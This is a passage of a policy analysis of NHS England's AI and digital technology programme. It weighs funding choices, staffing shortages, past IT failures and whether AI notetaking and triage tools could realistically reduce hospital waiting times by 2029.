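NHS England does not appear to have answered Horton directly. The nearest thing to a reply came from the Treasury in October, when John Healey announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in his Budget. Pye reports that the review is part of a "digital overhaul" of government meant to reduce spending. Given that aim, it will probably look for savings on admin and may not cover safeguards in much depth.

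Healey also announced strict tests for data centres and £140m for British AI firms whose products the NHS will use. He wanted the data to stay in Britain when the NHS uses AI to treat patients. That may reassure people who worry about where their records go, but it doesn't address how hospitals should choose or check AI tools.

### More GPs or more software?

In March NHS England defended the triage tool by saying "the money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs by other means. When Pulse repeated the remark in July, reader Douglas Callow replied in the comments, "The money is there, but NHSE is choosing to spend it differently."

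Only GPs can comment on Pulse, but just two commented on the article, so the comments don't show how many GPs agree. The other commenter, writing under a pseudonym, asked whether the algorithms were public and whether private owners would extract fees from the NHS for years. They gave the example of PATCHS, tracing its ownership through its parent company to a private equity firm. PATCHS was probably not the tool in the Sussex trial, but the question about long-term costs applies to any supplier.

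Callow's claim can be roughly checked. When Yvette Cooper became health secretary in July 2026, the RCGP pointed out that general practice was getting its lowest share of NHS funding in a decade. England had about 2,300 patients for every fully qualified full-time GP, 13% more than in 2015. With around 60 million patients, that means about 26,000 full-time GPs, and returning to the 2015 ratio would take about 3,400 more. Assuming a round £150,000 a year for each, they would cost about £500m a year, or 15% of the technology programme's annual budget.

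So the government could have paid for a large increase in GPs with a fairly small part of the money. NHS England couldn't simply have moved the money itself, because the Treasury allocated the £10bn to technology and much of it is capital funding, which can't be spent on salaries. The choice was mainly the government's, so NHS England's statement and Callow's can both be true.

Both money and training time limit how many GPs practices can hire. A new GP takes about ten years to train, but in July the RCGP drew attention to newly qualified GPs who were struggling to find jobs, which suggests that practices lack the money to employ doctors who are already available.

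The public seems to prefer spending on doctors. In the BMA's *New survey shows patients want more investment in doctors prioritised* (2026), 56% of respondents chose more doctors as their top priority for NHS spending, while 6% chose non-staffing areas. The BMA represents doctors, and its example of a non-staffing area was buildings and facilities, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would choose between a GP and an app that helps them see a GP sooner.

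Before the October Budget, the RCGP called for a "primary care investment standard", which would make funding for general practice rise in line with demand. It has not asked the government to take the money out of technology. On 28 October 2026, after the Budget, it welcomed exploring what AI could offer but said the Budget had failed to address general practice's longstanding problems. Some of those problems are technological. The college's research found that GPs lose 25 to 30 minutes a day to clunky IT, duplicated admin and work that belongs elsewhere in the NHS.

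## Can the programme be delivered by April 2028, and would waiting times fall?

Only the programme's AI triage tool has an April 2028 deadline. NHS England can probably switch it on for every NHS App user by then, but most GP practices are much less likely to be using it well. Notetaking has no national deadline, and patients will get the Single Patient Record in stages through to 2030. Hospital waiting times might not fall even if every tool is installed on time, because a trust could still treat no more patients than before.

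### Too few people to install it

In the plan leaked in March 2026, officials treated staffing as a bigger threat than the technology. They warned that cuts to national and local teams risked leaving about 35% of digital posts across the NHS vacant, and that the plan's ambitions "may not be deliverable" as a result, Digital Health News reported. Jon Hoeksma of Future Health Intelligence said that up to 35% of posts were already unfilled, whereas the officials described a risk, so the figure is only a rough guide to the current vacancy rate.

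Vacancies reduce the staff available for new projects by more than the vacancy rate. A trust with 20 digital posts might need ten people to keep its existing systems running, leaving ten to introduce new tools. If seven posts (35%) were empty, only three people would be left for that work. AI coding tools may let those three build more, but someone still has to write the safety case, train the doctors and persuade the clinic to change how it works.

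NHS England has the same problem nationally. In March, Bailie reported to its board for the committee that oversees technology and called the voluntary redundancy scheme "a material and currently unmitigated risk". The scheme was drawing scarce specialists away from cyber security. The committee suspected the deeper cause was that the NHS needs to be digital but doesn't know how to develop a technology workforce. In September the Health Foundation recommended a workforce plan for non-clinical teams, according to a summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Breaking the cycle* (2026).

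The committee was also worried that NHS England's Cyber Accelerator covered a wide range of actions without clear priorities and overlapped with a separate resilience programme. Progress was slow, too, on a national exercise the board had requested to rehearse how the health service would keep operating after a severe cyber attack. The AI rollout makes this rehearsal more important, because hospitals that rely on AI to write their notes will face more disruption when their systems go down.

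When NHS England's teams presented plans to speed up parts of the 10 Year Health Plan, nobody had yet assessed whether the work was technically or operationally deliverable. NHS England announced its accelerated rollout 14 weeks later, and may have made the assessment in between. The committee also noted that the benefits of the Single Patient Record would arrive in 2030, later than ministers had publicly suggested. It credited the teams with "genuine progress" and supported the general direction, but thought that the redundancies and the lack of permanent executive leaders would limit delivery unless addressed.

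The merger with the health department adds to the strain. NHS England is due to be abolished by March 2027, about two-thirds of the way through the London stage of the triage rollout. The people preparing the national launch will be changing employer, and some may leave. A single organisation could eventually make decisions faster, and the Health Bill would let ministers direct trusts that are slow to act, but these benefits will probably come too late to help much before April 2028.

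### What changed with the prime minister

Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told Digital Health News in July that success would depend on "consistency of delivery over the next 10 years". The NHS had three health secretaries in 2026.

The programme has survived the change of government leadership so far. The PSC's *What Andy Burnham and Yvette Cooper could mean for the NHS*, written soon after both took office, predicted more emphasis on social care, devolution and prevention, but not a complete departure from existing plans. Hoeksma's *What will Burnham as PM mean for NHS IT?*, written in June before the handover, suggested that Burnham might prefer the cheaper option of joining up existing regional records to building a national one. Hoeksma also expected Wes Streeting, the minister most closely associated with NHS technology, to become chancellor.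 John Healey got the job instead, which left the programme without its best-known champion at either the Treasury or the health department.

The technology doesn't seem to be among Cooper's priorities, though it doesn't necessarily conflict with them. In a speech on 18 November she announced new Neighbourhood Support Teams to give the most vulnerable patients personalised care and keep them out of hospital, according to Lister's *Neighbourhood Support Teams* (2026). These teams need shared records and working laptops. They also need staff and managers' attention, as does the AI rollout.

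Funding has changed more than policy. The King's Fund's *Andy Burnham as prime minister* called the possible transfer of NHS capital to defence an early sign of how he would govern, and the transfer went ahead. A plan published in June had already cut departments' capital budgets by 1% over four years, and the October Budget cut them by another 1% from 2027-28 to 2029-30, according to Coe's *The Budget* (2026). HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026) reports that the health department loses £1bn over four years.

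If technology took an equal share of the cuts, it would lose about £80m of its £4.5bn of capital, which is too little to stop the programme. NHS England has also described this money as protected. The larger risk is to trusts' ordinary capital budgets, which have to pay for replacing old computers. If trusts can't replace them, doctors whose laptops take ten minutes to start will get little benefit from a notetaking tool.

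Day-to-day funding, which pays for software subscriptions and trainers, is also tight. Burnham and Healey wrote to Cooper in October to confirm there would be little relief, according to Lister's *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes* (2026), which cites The Times. In November a think tank warned that inflation was eating into the NHS budget and putting waiting time targets at risk, according to PoliticsHome's *NHS Faces 'Perilous' Financial Situation, Think Tank Warns* (2026).

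Hoeksma also said that political uncertainty had led trusts to put their own plans and purchases on hold. A year after the government promised the £10bn, they were still waiting to see what they would get. The July announcement should have helped, although it didn't give any trust a budget.

### The National Programme for IT and the paperless NHS

Burnham was health secretary in 2009-10, when the government was winding down the body that ran the National Programme for IT, a failed attempt from 2002 to 2011 to digitise the NHS and connect its systems. The programme cost £7.3bn and delivered £3.7bn of benefits, according to Otto's *Anatomy of Success* (2026), a report for the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank. The £3.7bn may be a little low if it leaves out later benefits from systems that stayed in use.

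Forecast costs had more than doubled by the time ministers gave up. Otto writes that every major audit blamed the way national leaders imposed the systems without involving staff. One minister said that doctors and nurses had to go to great lengths to suit the software, and "IT became the enemy".

The next attempt came in 2013, when Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, set the NHS the simpler goal of going paperless by 2018. In July 2025 it was still spending £230m a year on paper records. Most trusts did eventually get electronic records, so the target may have helped, but a national date clearly wasn't enough to get the work done on time.

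Several things are better than in the 2000s. Trusts no longer have to start from paper. The programme is made up of many separate products, so a bad notetaking tool in one region need not make the others fail, and trusts can replace it. Doctors at some hospitals already use notetaking tools every day and seem to like them, whereas in the 2000s many were waiting for systems they had never asked for. The NHS App already has about 40 million users, who don't need to install anything new.

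The Single Patient Record looks most like the old programme, because it has to work across thousands of organisations and needs the public's trust. Otto says an extra two million patients withdrew permission to share their data after an earlier scheme to collect GP data for planning and research. If that happened again, doctors could find the new record empty for many patients.

A more recent change to the GP contract suggests that the triage tool could add to GPs' workload and worsen patient care. The change required practices to keep online requests open throughout their working hours. When the BMA surveyed GPs a month later, 75% reported a higher workload and 55% reported worse patient care. The BMA is a union and ran the survey during the most disruptive weeks, and GPs who were coping may have been less likely to answer. But the triage tool will also make it easier to contact a practice,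 and NHS England plans to launch it everywhere by a fixed date.

Some people inside the NHS think it is repeating its mistakes. One unnamed participant at a roundtable reported in Global Government Forum's *‘Groundhog Day’* (2026) said of its approach to AI, "We have taken a blueprint for messing this up". Participants criticised the frontline productivity programme for requiring organisations to show gains in the first year. That pressure gives trusts a reason to buy products that produce quick savings on paper and put off redesigning their clinics, which takes longer and probably matters more. Participants also worried that nobody knows what AI will cost in five years, as suppliers move towards charging by use. That pricing would make a successful rollout more expensive, because the NHS would use AI more.

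### When ten minutes saved adds nobody

A successful notetaking rollout would save the doctor a little time with every patient in a hypothetical four-hour hospital clinic with 12 appointments of 20 minutes each.

| Invented four-hour clinic | Ten minutes saved | Thirty minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per patient | 50 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Extra 20-minute appointments | 0 | 1 |
| Minutes left over | 10 | 10 |

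Saving ten minutes in each of three clinics adds no appointments, even though it totals half an hour, because the doctor can't carry the time over from one clinic to the next. Saving thirty minutes in a single clinic makes room for a thirteenth patient.

In the Great Ormond Street evaluation, the tool saved about 1.5 minutes per appointment. In this clinic that would add up to 18 minutes, just short of a slot. A manager could fit in a thirteenth patient by cutting every appointment to about 18 and a half minutes, but the clinic would then overrun whenever the tool saved less than usual. So the saving has to be reliable as well as large enough. If a tool saved thirty minutes on most days but five on the others, adding a patient would make the clinic run late on the bad days.

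The time saved also has to fall within clinic hours. Many doctors write their letters after clinic, and a tool that halves this work may let them go home earlier without adding any appointments.

The clinic also has to book the thirteenth patient and find a room, and perhaps a nurse, for the extra 20 minutes, and the doctor has to agree to see them. In July Sir Jim Mackey promised both more time with patients and shorter waiting lists. The saved time can go partly to each, but a doctor who spends the whole half hour talking longer to the 12 patients can't see a thirteenth. Participants at the roundtable worried that managers would instead use every saved minute to see more patients, leaving clinicians "always on".

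Trusts might use the time to save money instead, for example by paying for fewer evening clinics. In its *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, the government expects £8.95bn of NHS productivity gains in 2028-29, including £2.95bn from planned care. The NHS budget presumably relies on these gains already. If so, much of the time the tools save will go towards meeting existing plans, and only savings beyond that would bring waits down further than planned.

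A trust that has to choose between balancing its budget and running fuller clinics may well choose to balance its budget. In 2025-26, for example, the NHS broadly kept to its budget for the first time in over a decade, according to Warner's *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?* (2026), an Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) analysis. It did so partly because hospital activity grew more slowly.

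### What the thirteenth patient needs next

An extra appointment ends a patient's wait only if the doctor can treat or discharge them there. Suppose the invented clinic sees 100 extra patients over several months. Fifty need only advice or a prescription, so they come off the waiting list. Of the other 50, 30 need a scan and 20 need an operation. If the scanner and the operating theatre are already fully booked, these patients move from one queue to another and stay on the official list. Similarly, the LungIMPACT trial found that faster X-ray reports didn't lead to faster scans.

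Diagnostic tests look like the most immediate obstacle. NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026) reports that 1.92 million patients were waiting for one in May, the most since records began, even though the main waiting list was at its lowest in over three years. More clinic appointments would mean more people being referred for tests. None of the three AI tools performs scans, although AI that reads images may help where too few staff are available to read them.

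Beds are also short when A&E is busy, because emergency patients take them first. A&E departments had 2.35 million attendances in April 2026, the most for any April. Better records may free some beds by shortening stays. Otto reports that the average hospital stay is 5% shorter in highly digitised trusts. Those trusts may simply be better run, but if technology explains even part of the difference, it could do more for planned operations than faster notes would, because each freed bed can go to someone waiting for surgery.

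Even an excellent notetaking tool won't let a surgeon operate in a theatre closed by a leaking roof. The NHS repair bill has passed £17bn, according to *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026) in The Lowdown, a campaigning outlet that opposes the cuts. That is well above the £10bn budget of the technology programme.

### What health systems abroad suggest

The best evidence from abroad on notetaking comes from American hospitals. The time saved in the five-institution study would amount to eight minutes in the invented clinic, too little to see another patient. Doctors in the UCLA trial used the tools in only about a third of appointments, so a manager can't safely rely on them to book an extra patient.

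A few clinicians may save enough time to add appointments even if the average clinician doesn't, for example if those few save 30 minutes per session and many others save almost none. NHS trusts should therefore check each clinic's results before changing its schedule, instead of adding a patient to every clinic.

The American results may not carry over directly to the NHS. Many American hospitals earn a fee for each visit, so they have a strong reason to fill any gap in a doctor's day. Their record systems and note-writing habits also differ from the NHS's.

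A Health Foundation comparison of 14 high-income countries suggests that the NHS has a lot of room to improve, with or without AI. The foundation estimates that England could prevent roughly 18,500 to 20,600 more deaths from treatable conditions each year, within its existing budget, if it matched the best performers. It acknowledges that this kind of analysis can't easily establish cause and effect. It blames the NHS's poor productivity on short-term planning, fragmented accountability and too much complexity, and wants a stable five-year framework for planning and investment, whereas the technology programme has three years of funding.

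### How much could the tools take off the waiting list?

If the waiting list stayed at its August length, meeting the 2029 target of 92% within 18 weeks would mean cutting the number of longer waits from 2.56 million to about 590,000.

Referrals are running at 21.7 million a year, according to Kirby. At the recent growth rate of 3.3%, they would rise by about 700,000 a year.

The table roughly estimates what notetaking could add if some clinics fitted in a thirteenth patient. It assumes that every hospital clinic in England is like the hypothetical one and that extra appointments contribute as much to ending waits as existing ones. It ignores shortages of scans, beds and theatres, so the results are on the high side.

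| Share of clinics that add a patient | Extra clinic capacity | Extra waits ended per year, at most | Referral growth this would absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.1% | 450,000 | 8 months |
| Half | 4.2% | 900,000 | 15 months |
| All | 8.3% | 1.8 million | 30 months |

Even a quarter of clinics seems optimistic, because the typical saving at Great Ormond Street was slightly less than one appointment slot. Still, 450,000 extra patients a year would be a real achievement for a piece of software. But the gain happens once, when clinics adopt the tool, while referrals have been rising every year. At the current rate, eight months of growth in referrals would put the list under as much pressure as before.

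The triage tool could reduce referrals by sending some people to pharmacies, or increase them by helping others reach a GP. Most of its users will get it only in the final year before the waiting time target, so the effect on hospital waits by 2029 is likely to be small either way. Copilot's link to waiting times is even less direct, though medical secretaries who use it to send letters faster may prevent some patients from being overlooked between appointments.

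The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026*, published in November 2026 with the technology programme already under way, concluded that NHS performance had stabilised under Labour but that the service was unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals because of the competing demands on it. The technology programme also faces many competing demands. NHS England is cutting staff while it takes on more digital work, and it wants half of the frontline money to go to community services while ministers judge hospitals on their waiting lists.

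In an earlier, slightly more hopeful forecast, the IFS thought the NHS could get 86% of waits under 18 weeks by mid-2029 in the best case, according to Healthcare Management's *Government likely to miss 18-week target, says IFS*. Since then the share has stalled at around 65%. The Health Foundation has warned that the gains up to March 2026 may have come from short-term measures that will be hard to keep up. If so, part of what the AI tools save will be used to replace those measures before it reduces waits any further.

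NHS Online could affect hospital waits more directly than anything else in the July announcement, because it is supposed to provide appointments rather than save minutes of staff time. Its planned 8.5 million appointments and assessments over three years would average 2.8 million a year, far more than the table suggests for notetaking, though a patient may need several of them. But it will not start until the end of 2027, and it still depends on doctors working extra hours.
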